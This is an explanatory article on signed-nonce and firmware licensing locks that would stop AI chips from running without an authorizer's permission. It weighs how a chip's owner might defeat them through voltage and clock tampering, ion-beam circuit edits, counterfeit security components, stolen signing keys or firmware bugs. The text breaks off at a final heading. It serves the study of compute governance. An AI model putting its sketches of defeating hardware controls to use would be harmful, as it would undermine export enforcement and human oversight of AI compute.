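# Signed-nonce authorization on AI chips: can it resist the chip's owner?

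## Why a chip would be locked against its own owner

Signed-nonce authorization is a proposed way to stop an AI chip from running without permission. The chip generates a fresh random number, called a nonce (short for "number used once"). An outside body, the authorizer, signs the nonce with a secret key and sends back the signature, which serves as a license for a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that much computation, it stops until it receives a license for a new nonce. The scheme has not yet been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern AI through its hardware, rates off-switches built into the chip as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

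The lock on an AI chip has to work against the chip's owner, whereas most security hardware protects the owner from other people. The owner here is whoever physically holds the chip, who may be a lawful buyer whose permission has run out or a smuggler who never had any. Both have a reason to open the chip and the physical access to try.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) focuses on two kinds of governance hardware, one that lets governments or auditors see how developers build AI models and one that enforces rules on developers. The lock is purely an enforcement mechanism, because it can stop the chip from working but reveals nothing about what the chip computes.

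### A chip in an unknown building

In March 2026 the US Justice Department announced an indictment that describes the kind of case the lock is meant to address (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. False documents allegedly named the company as the end user, but large numbers of the servers were sent on to China in unmarked boxes, including about $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers for the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, one of them and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

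The research organization Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that a total of 290,000 to 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled to China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered; Epoch AI guesses between 10% and 80%. Customs records also suggest smuggling. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

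A government that learns of such a shipment afterwards can do little about the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), the most detailed design for a lock of this kind, grants that guarding the data center is the most straightforward way to control chips. But chips keep ending up in places with little oversight, for commercial and strategic reasons. A remote "off" command would not help either, because the chip may be in an unknown location, behind shielding, with no internet connection, and the owner has every reason to keep it that way.

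Petrie's answer is a deadman's switch. The chip has no permission to run when it powers on, and any permission it receives runs out with use. If the owner hides the chip from the authorizer, it stops working once its remaining permission is used up.

Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, describes early pay-television systems in which every customer received a card that opened all channels. The operator then broadcast messages cancelling the channels that the customer had not paid for. Customers kept watching those channels by putting a small device between the card and the decoder to block the messages. Any scheme that relies on sending a device a message to disable it has this weakness when the device's owner controls the connection. The deadman's switch avoids it, but a lawful owner who loses contact with the authorizer also loses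 the use of the chips.

### The parts and the vocabulary

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Its circuits are on a thin piece of silicon called the die. Some of what an accelerator does is determined by its wiring, which nobody can change after manufacture without physically altering the die. The rest is determined by firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the device, which the manufacturer can update. A lock can be built into the wiring or the firmware. Firmware would be the fastest way to add a lock to existing chips, but Petrie warns that a sophisticated physical attack could then succeed by defeating a single point.

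The permission relies on public-key cryptography, which uses keys in pairs. The holder of the private key can sign a message by attaching a value that nobody without that key can feasibly compute, and anyone with the matching public key can check this digital signature. In Petrie's main design, the authorizer keeps the private key and the chip carries only the public one, so an owner who reads out every bit on the chip still cannot sign a license. The nonce prevents the owner from recording one valid license and feeding it to the chip again every day.

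The last two parts of the lock are the allowance and the gate. The allowance is a counter that tracks how much permitted work is left. A valid license raises it, and use lowers it. The gate is the circuit or firmware that blocks the chip's normal function when the allowance reaches zero.

Security engineers distinguish three kinds of physical protection that policy papers tend to blur. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter or read. Tamper-evident hardware may be easy to break into, but it shows afterwards that someone has done so. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to an attack, usually by erasing its secrets. These ideas predate the microchip. Anderson writes that couriers carried paper cipher keys in "tattle-tale containers" that showed signs of opening, and that some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case.

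Tamper evidence on a smuggled chip is useful only if an inspector eventually examines the chip. A tamper response can't rely on erasing a secret if the chip stores only a public key, so the chip would have to disable itself instead.

### What changes when the adversary owns the device

In computer security, an "adversary" is anyone who tries to get around a protection. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), applies the word to an ordinary company evading a regulation. The report also explains that the security features already on commercial chips cannot simply be reused to stop such a company, because their designers did not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access. A cloud company wants to protect customers who share a machine from one another, and it already guards the building. Ansari, citing an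 analysis by the research institute RAND, writes that the H100's security features likewise do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack.

The owner supplies the chip's power, clock signal and cooling, and attackers have exploited each of these. Some early payphone cards took the voltage for writing to memory from a separate contact. People covered that contact with sticky tape so the card could not record spent credit, which turned a limited allowance of calls into unlimited free ones. On other cards, attackers slowed the clock until a cheap electron microscope could track the voltages on the chip's surface. Cooling can also help an attacker, because below about −20°C some memory keeps its contents for several seconds after the power goes off.

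Designers can add alarms for abnormal voltages, frequencies and temperatures, but every alarm sometimes goes off by mistake. Anderson points out that a device that destroys itself when frozen can't be shipped reliably by air, because an aircraft hold can reach −40°C. His group bought security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. The trade-off looks worse for AI accelerators, since a false alarm could ruin a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars.

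A tamper response deters a thief who has only one device, because a single mistake can end the attack. An owner with a crate of identical chips can destroy some of them to learn how the rest work. Attackers broke smartcards (plastic cards with a small computer on a chip) largely this way. Anderson reports that almost none of the real attacks on them used inside information, and that most began with a card the attacker had bought in a shop. However, destroying spares teaches the attacker only what the chips have in common. If each chip holds a different secret, the secret read from one is no use on another.

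Finally, a device owner can work on the chip unobserved for as long as they like. The makers of bank security modules used to set the electronics in hard epoxy, on the theory that a guard standing next to the maintenance engineer would notice any drilling. Anderson thinks this theory is weak even for banks, since the guard does not understand what the engineer is doing. He says getting through the epoxy is "just a matter of patience" for an attacker left alone with the module.

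An owner trying to defeat the lock has two disadvantages. The first is that the chip has to keep working after the attack. A pay-TV pirate only needed to get a key out of a card and could then throw the card away, whereas the owner of a locked accelerator wants to run it hard for months. Petrie's design uses this by placing many small locks beside the circuits that do useful work, so that a clumsy attack ruins the circuits the owner wants to use.

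The other is that locked chips matter less the longer they take to unlock. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. At that pace, a stock of chips that takes three years to unlock loses about fifteen-sixteenths of its capacity relative to the new chips then being sold, so a lock that only delays the owner can still achieve most of its purpose.

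### Whom the lock has to stop

Petrie says the lock should prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, meaning 10,000 or more. The main adversary is a well-funded non-state group, such as a clandestine project with $1 billion and serious hardware expertise, that wants to unlock chips at scale secretly. A more ambitious goal is to also resist a state that attacks the chips openly. That state may have helped design or make the chips, and may know unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie also asks that nobody be able to use the security circuits to block lawful users' chips, leak their data or corrupt their computations.

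Epoch AI lists twelve cases of alleged chip diversion, and nine of them involve fewer than 10,000 chips. A lock that only just met Petrie's goal could let all nine through. But the two largest cases account for roughly 130,000 of the 157,000 chips on the list, so a 10,000-chip threshold still catches most of the volume. The threshold's weakness is that smugglers trade with each other. If one of them found a cheap way to unlock chips and sold it to the others, the nine small cases would amount to one large one.

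Ansari sorts adversaries into tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid license costs or reporting duties would mostly attack logic, by exploiting weakly protected firmware, disguising workloads, or using mistakes in the code that validates licenses. Protections that already exist in some form on chips like the H100 can in principle counter these attacks. Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries could add physical attacks on selected chips, such as inferring secrets from a chip's power consumption or disturbing its voltage while it checks a license. States have laboratories that can open chips, probe their wiring and edit circuits with a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that cuts and deposits material at nanometer scale. Ansari considers such editing economically implausible across thousands of chips, even for a state, and sees a more serious danger in states inserting a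 backdoor during design or manufacturing, which every chip in the production run would carry.

In 1991, IBM proposed a similar ranking of attackers, from clever outsiders to knowledgeable insiders to funded organizations. Anderson calls it "a bit dated" because clever outsiders can now rent the equipment that funded organizations use. Time on an ion beam cost about a hundred dollars an hour when he wrote. The funded organizations also include commercial competitors and university groups as well as national laboratories.

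This is a fair objection to Ansari's tiers too. Petrie's covert project is not a state, but with a billion dollars it could rent many of the capabilities that Ansari attributes only to states. Finding staff would be harder, since according to Anderson skilled reverse engineers are the scarce resource, and keeping them quiet would be harder still.

CNAS divides the problem into minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, according to how openly the adversary can act. This is probably the more useful division for judging a lock. A government acting openly can seize a data center and have its best laboratories work on the chips. A covert project with the same budget has to hide its purchases and electricity use for as long as the chips run.

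### One chip, ten thousand chips, and being found out

People arguing about these locks often conflate three questions: whether someone can unlock one chip, whether someone can unlock ten thousand cheaply, and whether anyone would notice.

History suggests that an attacker trying to break a single chip has the advantage. In 2001 Anderson wrote that he knew of no technology that could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. A few years later, after pay-TV companies and banks had spent heavily on defense, he estimated that an attack would take perhaps a year and over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. By 2019 he thought attackers were catching up again, and he expected the cost of cloning a card to fall through the tens of thousands of dollars. These figures don't apply directly to AI accelerators, which are made with processes below 7 nanometers. Security chips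 of that time mostly had features of around 100 nanometers, which are easier to see and touch. Still, a billion-dollar project might be able to unlock a single H100-class chip.

Ten thousand chips are a different problem, and a little algebra shows why. Let *F* be the one-time cost of working out an attack, *n* the number of working chips wanted, *p* the price of a locked chip, *m* the cost of the work on each chip and *y* the fraction of chips that survive it. Then

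cost per working chip = *F*/*n* + (*p* + *m*)/*y*

Petrie's budget of a billion dollars for 10,000 chips allows $100,000 for each working chip. In one case on Epoch AI's list, 10,000 H100s cost about $250 million, so *p* is $25,000. If the research costs $100 million and half the chips are destroyed in the process (both figures are illustrative), the project can spend up to $20,000 on the work for each chip it attempts. At Anderson's rental price, that buys 200 hours on an ion beam. But attempting 20,000 chips would take four million machine-hours, or more than 450 machines running day and night for a year, so the project would run short of machines and operators well before it ran short of money.

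The calculation changes when *m* is close to zero. A firmware flaw or a stolen signing key may be very expensive to obtain, but whoever has it can use it on every chip at once without damaging any of them. Pay-TV cards often shared one secret, so a single break let pirates sell hundreds of thousands of counterfeits, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card gets only one person's account.

Attacks that are easy to repeat on other chips tend to exploit flaws in logic. Anderson and his students spent years on the IBM 4758, a security module for banks with the highest physical rating then available. They never found a way through its hardware, but they found that a programmer could make it leak keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. Unlocking one chip with an ion beam therefore shows much less about the lock than unlocking one with a software bug, which is more likely to work on other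 chips.

Whether anyone would notice tampering depends on who is inspecting and what they are inspecting. Ansari asks only for tamper evidence against states, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating at nuclear sites. CNAS likewise thinks tamper evidence could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. This suits a treaty whose members let inspectors in, but it does little in a case like the one in the indictment, where inspectors were allegedly shown a warehouse of dummy servers while the real ones were in another country. Tamper evidence adds nothing against a state that unlocks chips openly, so there the lock has to rely entirely on being expensive to break.

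Without extra monitoring, the authorizer can see when a chip stops sending nonces. This may mean that its owner has unlocked it, since a working chip under license has to keep sending them and an unlocked chip does not. But chips that are in storage or broken also stop sending nonces, and a careful owner might keep requesting licenses even for unlocked chips.

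## How a chip asks for and checks permission to run

Policy papers often call this arrangement offline licensing, because the chip needs a steady supply of licenses but no internet connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that governments and AI developers might adopt it if the risks of AI warranted it, or for buyers they trust less.

Petrie puts the lock into a small circuit called a security block and repeats that circuit thousands of times across the die. Each block works independently, with its own nonce, signature check and allowance, so the protocol is easiest to follow in a single block.

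### One cycle of the protocol

When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so the block does not perform the part of the chip's work that it controls. Petrie's minimal example of such work is a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. To carry messages in and out of the chip, some other circuits must run even without a license. Petrie suggests using a small on-chip processor for this, of the kind Nvidia already builds into its products.

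The block then draws a 128-bit nonce from a true random number generator (TRNG), a circuit that turns physical noise into random bits. Petrie's version uses a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates whose output switches between 0 and 1 at slightly irregular intervals.

The untrusted owner passes the nonce to the authorizer. This is safe because the nonce isn't secret. The owner can copy or delay it, and altering it only produces a license that the block will reject. The nonce can travel over any channel, including a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device.

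If the authorizer approves, it signs the nonce and sends the signature back as a license. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the chip's wiring. Petrie prefers wiring to memory that the manufacturer fills in later, because with wiring nobody can load the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. It subtracts one each time it performs its operation and stops at zero. The next license has to match a new nonce.

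The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so the block doesn't need a trustworthy clock. An owner who slows the chip down, as attackers did with smartcards, gets the same amount of work over a longer time. The counter can also be small. A block that performs 1.4 billion operations a second, matching a typical clock rate for an AI chip, performs about 6 × 10¹³ in twelve hours, which fits in a 46-bit counter.

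Because the allowance starts at zero after every power-on, a licensed chip loses its permission to run when someone unplugs it to divert it to another building. A power cut or a routine restart also wipes out a lawful owner's allowance. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days so that chips can keep working through a network failure, but even a long license doesn't survive a restart. The owner can't stockpile spare licenses either, because the restarted chip generates new nonces that nobody has signed yet.

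Restarts also complicate the authorizer's job, because an owner could request several licenses in a row to build up a reserve and blame the extra requests on power failures. A cap on the allowance inside each block would limit this.

Petrie estimates that each chip has to send out only about 10 kilobytes of nonces, roughly what 1,000 blocks would produce (1,000 nonces of 128 bits come to 16 kilobytes). But Petrie notes that even this may worry the operators of data centers that are deliberately cut off from the internet. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so an operator can't tell by inspection whether a compromised chip is hiding secrets in its nonces. If 10,000 chips each sent 10 kilobytes twice a day, they would send 200 megabytes a day in total. That is more than enough to leak passwords and documents, but leaking a terabyte of AI model weights would take almost 14 years.

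### What a valid signature guarantees

Petrie proposes using the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used signature method. The authorizer's private key is a large number *d*. The public key is a point on an elliptic curve, *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed, published point and *dG* means *G* added to itself *d* times under the curve's addition rule. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover *d* from *Q* in a reasonable time.

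To sign a nonce, the authorizer converts it to a number *h*, picks a fresh secret number *k*, and computes

*r* = the x-coordinate of *kG*

*s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k*

with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed prime number. The license is the pair (*r*, *s*). The security block accepts it if

the x-coordinate of (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q* equals *r*

The check works because replacing *Q* with *dG* turns the left-hand side into ((*h* + *rd*)/*s*)*G*, which is *kG*. The authorizer needs *d* and *k* to produce a license, but the block can check it without them.

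So if the circuit works as designed, the owner cannot forge a license or use one on a block that is waiting for a different nonce.

None of this protects the circuit that does the checking. The calculation produces a single yes-or-no signal. A "yes" raises a counter, which lets data through. An owner who can force the signal to "yes", freeze the counter or route data around the block can run the chip without a signature.

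The position of the lock matters for the same reason. If it were on a separate chip beside the accelerator, it would have to send the accelerator a signal meaning "cleared to run", and the owner could record and replay that signal forever, however good the cryptography behind it was. A commenter called robo made this argument on the forum LessWrong, probably in late 2024 or early 2025, and concluded that the check has to take place inside the accelerator. The exchange is collected in *All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies*.

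The authorizer also can't tell which chip a nonce came from. A block in Petrie's main design holds a public key and a random number, neither of which distinguishes it from other blocks. A company with permission to run 1,000 chips could leave them switched off and submit nonces from 1,000 smuggled chips instead. The authorizer would still control how much computation it licensed, but not where that computation happened. Petrie suggests giving each batch of chips a different key, to limit the damage if someone steals a key. The authorizer could then also tell which batch a license was going to.

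### The odds of a repeated nonce

An old license becomes useful again only if a block draws a nonce that the authorizer has already signed. Blocks that share a public key would accept each other's licenses if their nonces happened to match, so the calculation has to cover every license ever issued. Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips, with two licenses per block per day for five years:

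10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹² licenses

The paper gives the count as 36 × 10¹², which is ten times too high and would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error makes no practical difference because there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible nonces. The chance that a new nonce matches an old license is about 1 in 10²⁶ with the corrected count and 1 in 10²⁵ with the printed one.

These odds are for a single draw, and an owner can make a block draw again by restarting it. Suppose an owner has a copy of every license ever issued and 10,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each, and can somehow make every block draw a million nonces per second. The first match, which would unlock one block for half a day, would still take about 300,000 years on average, or 30,000 with the higher license count.

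Much shorter nonces would be unsafe. With 64-bit nonces, about one in five million would match an old license, so a single block generating a thousand nonces per second would find a match in about an hour and a half.

All of this assumes the nonces are random. An owner who can disturb the noise source may be able to make nonces repeat, and then making them longer offers little protection.

### Two other ways to stop reuse

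It is hard to verify that a random number generator is working properly, so Petrie also describes a block that doesn't need one. Its nonce is the block's unique serial number followed by a count of the licenses the block has used. The count has to survive when the power goes off. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, guessed that AI accelerators normally have no rewritable memory that can do this. Cale worried that an attacker might reset such a memory to the value it had when the chip last asked for permission, which would make the old license valid again.

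Petrie proposes keeping the count in antifuses, memory bits that the chip can write only once. Each license uses up one bit. Petrie calculates that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licenses over five years, which would use 1,825. The remaining 175 would allow about one restart every ten days, since a restarted block also needs a new license. Petrie's replay calculation assumes two licenses a day, and at that rate the bits would run out in less than three years. Adding antifuses would fix this but take up some more space.

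Writing an antifuse takes a high voltage, which the block would get from an outside circuit, probably one shared with other blocks. Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might disable this supply. The count would then never advance, and one license would work forever. The block could guard against this by confirming that the bit has changed before it raises the allowance, but an attacker could try to disrupt that check too.

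The stored count has an advantage that Petrie doesn't mention. Since the nonce includes the block's serial number, the authorizer knows which block can use the license and can refuse to sign for chips reported stolen. The owner can submit a false serial number, but the resulting license won't work on the stolen chip.

Robo's proposal on LessWrong uses encryption instead of signatures. Nvidia would rent out its chips rather than sell them, and customers would pay for computation as they went. Dozens to thousands of "toll units" on each chip would block signal lines until the customer had paid. To request more credit, a toll unit picks a random 128-bit word, stores it, and encrypts a copy with a public key unique to that unit. The encrypted copy goes to Nvidia, which alone has the matching private key, and Nvidia decrypts it and sends the word back. If the reply matches the stored word, the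 unit adds credit to its counter. An old reply can't be reused because each request uses a new random word.

Giving each unit its own key pair also lets the seller identify which unit is requesting permission, and a stolen private key unlocks only one unit. But a million chips with 1,000 units each would need a billion key pairs. The manufacturer also could not build the public keys into the wiring, which is the same on every chip of a given design. Each chip would need some memory that the factory writes individually.

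The bigger drawback of a toll unit is that it must keep the random word secret until the reply arrives, which could take hours if the messages travel by hand. An owner who could read the word from the chip, or predict it, could supply the correct reply without contacting Nvidia. Petrie's nonces only have to be different each time, and it does no harm if the owner can read or predict them. Signatures are therefore the better choice against an owner with a laboratory and plenty of spare chips.

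Petrie recommends putting several types of block on the same chip, including some that share a secret with the authorizer. If half the blocks used random nonces and half used stored counts, an owner who learned to make the random numbers repeat would still have to defeat the other half.

### When the allowance runs out

In Petrie's design, a block with no allowance stops working completely. This is the right outcome for a smuggled chip, because the owner can't use it, but it can be harsh on a lawful customer whose license arrives late. Training a large model involves thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so one stopped chip can hold up all the others.

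A gentler option is to let an unlicensed chip run at a small, fixed fraction of its normal speed, such as 1%. A buyer could then test new chips before the first license arrived, and a technician could diagnose faults. But the output of many slowed chips adds up. At 1% of normal speed, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling would do the work of 6,600 at full speed, which is below the 10,000 that Petrie counts as a large number. At 2%, they would do the work of 13,200, which is above it.

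The license could also set the limit. Ansari describes a RAND proposal that builds on counters already in the H100. These track quantities such as arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and data sent to other chips, and extra circuitry could enforce the license's maximum for each. A chip might then work freely on its own but have a connection to other chips too slow for large training runs. Ansari considers repurposed counters the cheapest form of on-chip metering but also the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

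Chip makers already sell processors with some functions locked. Byrne's *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* describes one example, Intel On Demand. Intel builds extra features into its Sapphire Rapids server processors, disables them in certain models, and lets customers pay to enable them after purchase.

Intel's documentation also describes an attestation service for the program. Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own identity and state. Here it lets the customer's system authenticate the On Demand hardware and check its firmware. A Petrie block could not produce an attestation because it has no secret to sign with.

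Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can ship working circuits disabled and switch them on later at the customer's site. It is weak evidence that such a lock can resist a determined owner. The buyer of a locked Intel processor already has a useful machine and would gain only a few features by breaking the lock, while the owner of a fully locked accelerator would gain the use of the entire chip.

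### Slowing down by degrees

The third possibility is a chip that slows down in steps. Ma and Forzani (2026) tested this idea with two Princeton colleagues in July 2026, in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They were addressing a different danger, an AI model that misbehaves while running on hardware its operator is entitled to use. Since it may be unclear whether such a model is dangerous, they wanted a response whose strength could be adjusted to the level of suspicion.

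The researchers used a simulator instead of building a chip. The simulator models a graphics processor cycle by cycle, and they set it up to resemble Nvidia's A100. They then ran the main calculations that language models perform, which fall into two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. During decode, it generates the answer one piece at a time. The researchers restricted different parts of the memory system, cutting resources to as little as one-eighth of normal or increasing delays to as much as eight times normal, and measured how much performance fell.

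They settled on four controls. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that all of the chip's processing cores share. The fourth acts on "shared memory", which despite its name is a small, fast memory inside each core. The table gives the performance lost at the deepest cut and the number of added flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit.

| What the control restricts | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Added flip-flops |
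|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared memory access | 63% | 17% | 0 |

About 10,000 flip-flops is a negligible addition to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. The addition is small partly because the designs reuse familiar techniques. To shrink the cache, for example, the chip stops placing new data in some of the cache's slots. Data already in those slots stays usable until the chip replaces it, so this control is the slowest to take full effect. It needs about 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed (the paper says 50 milliseconds). Bandwidth and shared-memory cuts take full effect within 7,000 cycles.

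Reducing the cache size slows prefill severely but barely affects decode, and adding delay does the opposite. A lock would need both controls, because the owner of an unlicensed chip restricted by only one could assign it to the phase that still ran at nearly full speed. The simulations covered only running finished models, not training them. Training relies on large matrix multiplications much as prefill does, so it would probably respond similarly, but nobody has tested this.

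Ma and Forzani also ran six other kinds of workload, including graphics and scientific computing, and found that the memory controls mostly slowed these much less than the targeted language-model calculations. The main exception was a physics simulation that relies heavily on shared memory. Switching off processing cores slowed nearly everything. The memory controls would therefore be better for a lawful customer, who could carry on with other work while waiting for a license.

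For a smuggled chip, slowing only some kinds of work has little value, and an 80% loss is too small, since 10,000 chips at one-fifth speed still do the work of 2,000. Combining controls doesn't necessarily help much, because most pairs caused less slowdown together than their separate effects would predict, though a few caused more. The strongest single control for prefill was the clock of the network that moves data around the chip. Running that clock at one-eighth speed cut performance by 87%. The researchers left it off their list because it slows all kinds of work, but that would be an advantage in a lock against smugglers.

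The study provides no evidence that the controls could survive an attack by the chip's owner. Its threat model includes a hostile person with physical access to the chip but assumes that nobody can alter the hardware. Given that assumption, its conclusion that software cannot get around the limits is reasonable. But an owner with an ion beam could try to change the circuit that sets the throttling level.

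In one arrangement that Ma and Forzani discuss, a trusted authority sends a signed command to slow the chip down, and they recognize that an adversary may try to block the command. For licensing to work as a deadman's switch, the chip would instead have to be slow by default and need a valid license to lift the limit.

Throttling seems most useful as a warning before a full stop. A chip could slow down when its allowance ran low and halt when it ran out, so a lawful owner would notice a missing license before losing a training run. A smuggler would get a little more work out of each chip's last license only if the slowed period were added to the normal allowance rather than taken from it.

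## Licensing through firmware on existing chips

In January 2024, CNAS and RAND outlined offline licensing but did not work out a specific design. That April, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) described the simplest version that might run on existing hardware. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that the system could be on both new and previously sold chips within a year, whereas a lock in the hardware itself would take two to four years.

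### Numbered licenses

A license in this design is a small signed file containing one chip's identity number, a license number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. Nvidia (2024) lists a top clock speed of 1.785 billion cycles per second for the H100 NVL. At that speed, the license would last about six and a half days.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely, which makes them easy to write rules about. A chip probably has several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering. The drawback for a lawful owner is that an idle chip may use up its license almost as fast as a busy one.

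When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a stored license. It accepts one only if

- the chip number matches its own;
- the license number is higher than that of any license it has already used;
- the allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for example);
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

The firmware then records the license number and adds the permitted cycles to the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts and checks for another stored license, which it can use without contacting the regulator.

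Numbering the licenses lets the regulator sign them without first receiving a nonce from the chip. The owner of an isolated data center could email a list of chip numbers. But the owner can also hoard numbered licenses, and the chip needs a reliable record of which ones it has used. Petrie suggests keeping this record in eFuses, which, like antifuses, the chip can write only once. A chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per license, 100 fuses would last five years only if every license covered at least 18 days and the chip never restarted.

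Petrie offers a fallback for chips without suitable memory. Each time the chip boots, it generates a request containing random data, and the regulator signs it. This is an early form of the signed-nonce scheme. Petrie's 2024 paper treats it as an added complication, but the 2025 design makes it the main method.

### What the chip needs already

The design relies on secure boot, which means the chip won't start firmware that doesn't carry the manufacturer's signature. The signature check begins at a root of trust, the component that all the other security checks depend on. Without secure boot, an owner could write and run firmware with no license check.

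The chip needs rollback protection as well as secure boot, because secure boot would still accept the manufacturer's older signed firmware, which has no license check. With rollback protection, the chip stores a minimum version number, *r*, that can only increase, and it starts firmware of version *v* only if the signature is valid and *v* ≥ *r*. Installing the licensing firmware achieves little until someone also raises *r* above the last version without a license check.

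Both *r* and the record of used licenses have to be in memory that the owner can't rewrite. If the record is in ordinary flash memory, the owner can save a copy before using a license and restore it afterwards. Signing the record doesn't help, because the old copy has a valid signature too.

Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has most of this. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a root of trust on the die that allows only firmware signed by Nvidia to start. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents anyone from altering it until the next reset. Nvidia's 2024 product brief for the H100 NVL describes a separate security device, the CEC, that checks the firmware before the processor may boot from it and provides rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the H100 must contain some protected memory, because rollback protection requires it,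 but could not tell how much was free for recording licenses.

Published information on later chips is thinner. Nvidia advertises a hardware root of trust in its Blackwell generation, including the B200 and B300, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* describes hardware-based attestation on the newer Rubin chips. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrading one H100-generation firmware package from version 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported" for customers using its Secure AI features. This could mean that the chip refuses the older firmware or only that Nvidia won't help a customer who installs it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an experimental study of these security features, relies on informed speculation where direct information is unavailable.

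Nvidia built many of these protections for confidential computing, a mode that keeps a customer's data secret from whoever runs the machine. Nertney confirms that this mode is not meant to stop "sophisticated physical attacks". The mode disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips, but the machine's operator can turn the mode off. A license check would need such protections to be on all the time, whatever the operator preferred.

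### One failure is enough

The firmware lock works only if every part of it holds. If, for illustration, four parts each had a 90% chance of surviving for the life of the chip, and failed independently, all four would survive only about 66% of the time. A failure in some parts would also unlock every chip of that model.

One of these links is the quality of the firmware. Suppose version 5 contains a bug that lets a program skip the license check. Nvidia fixes the bug in version 6 and asks owners to raise *r* to 6. Lawful owners may do so, but a smuggler whose chips have *r* = 5 or lower can keep version 5 forever. The authorizer can't force an update by withholding licenses, because the bug has made licenses unnecessary. Petrie acknowledges this and recommends thorough testing before each release, but testing won't catch everything. Nvidia's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version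 26.08.1*, for one of its newer AI servers, includes security updates for "potential vulnerabilities" in the part of the server that holds the AI chips.

Another weakness is the manufacturer's signing key. Anyone who steals it, or persuades an employee to misuse it, can produce firmware that the chips will accept as genuine. Petrie wants an independent regulator to approve licenses, because a manufacturer might not want the bad publicity of denying them to its customers. But the regulator's public key is inside firmware that the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could replace that key or remove the check. The regulator's independence therefore depends on law and organization, not on cryptography.

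The CEC is also vulnerable to physical attack because it is a separate component on the H100's circuit board. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Putting the “verifier” on the same chip as the GPU* suggested replacing it with a counterfeit, which would be much simpler than editing the die. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites 2023 reports of assembly lines converting consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers, so reworking circuit boards in bulk is probably not much of an obstacle.

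It is less clear what a counterfeit would achieve. During a shortage of CEC chips, Nvidia sold versions of the A100 and several other cards from the generation before the H100 that had no CEC chip. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* explains that these cards still had secure boot and rollback protection, because the main root of trust was inside the processor. They lacked firmware attestation, remote updates that bypass the host computer, and key revocation, which makes a card stop accepting a signing key that Nvidia no longer trusts.

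If the H100 divides the work in the same way, a counterfeit CEC might let an owner run firmware signed with a stolen key that Nvidia had since revoked, but it wouldn't let the owner run unsigned firmware. Enforcing the revocation would then depend on a part that the owner can replace. According to the H100 NVL brief, the CEC also provides secure boot and rollback protection, so a counterfeit might do more damage on the H100 than on the older cards.

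Petrie also lists attacks on the cycle counter and on the mechanism that halts the chip, and has no general defense against either. Petrie concedes that physical attacks remain possible, but hopes that they would need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That seems reasonable for attacks on the die, but less so for replacing a component on the board. It doesn't apply to a firmware bug or a stolen key.

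### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

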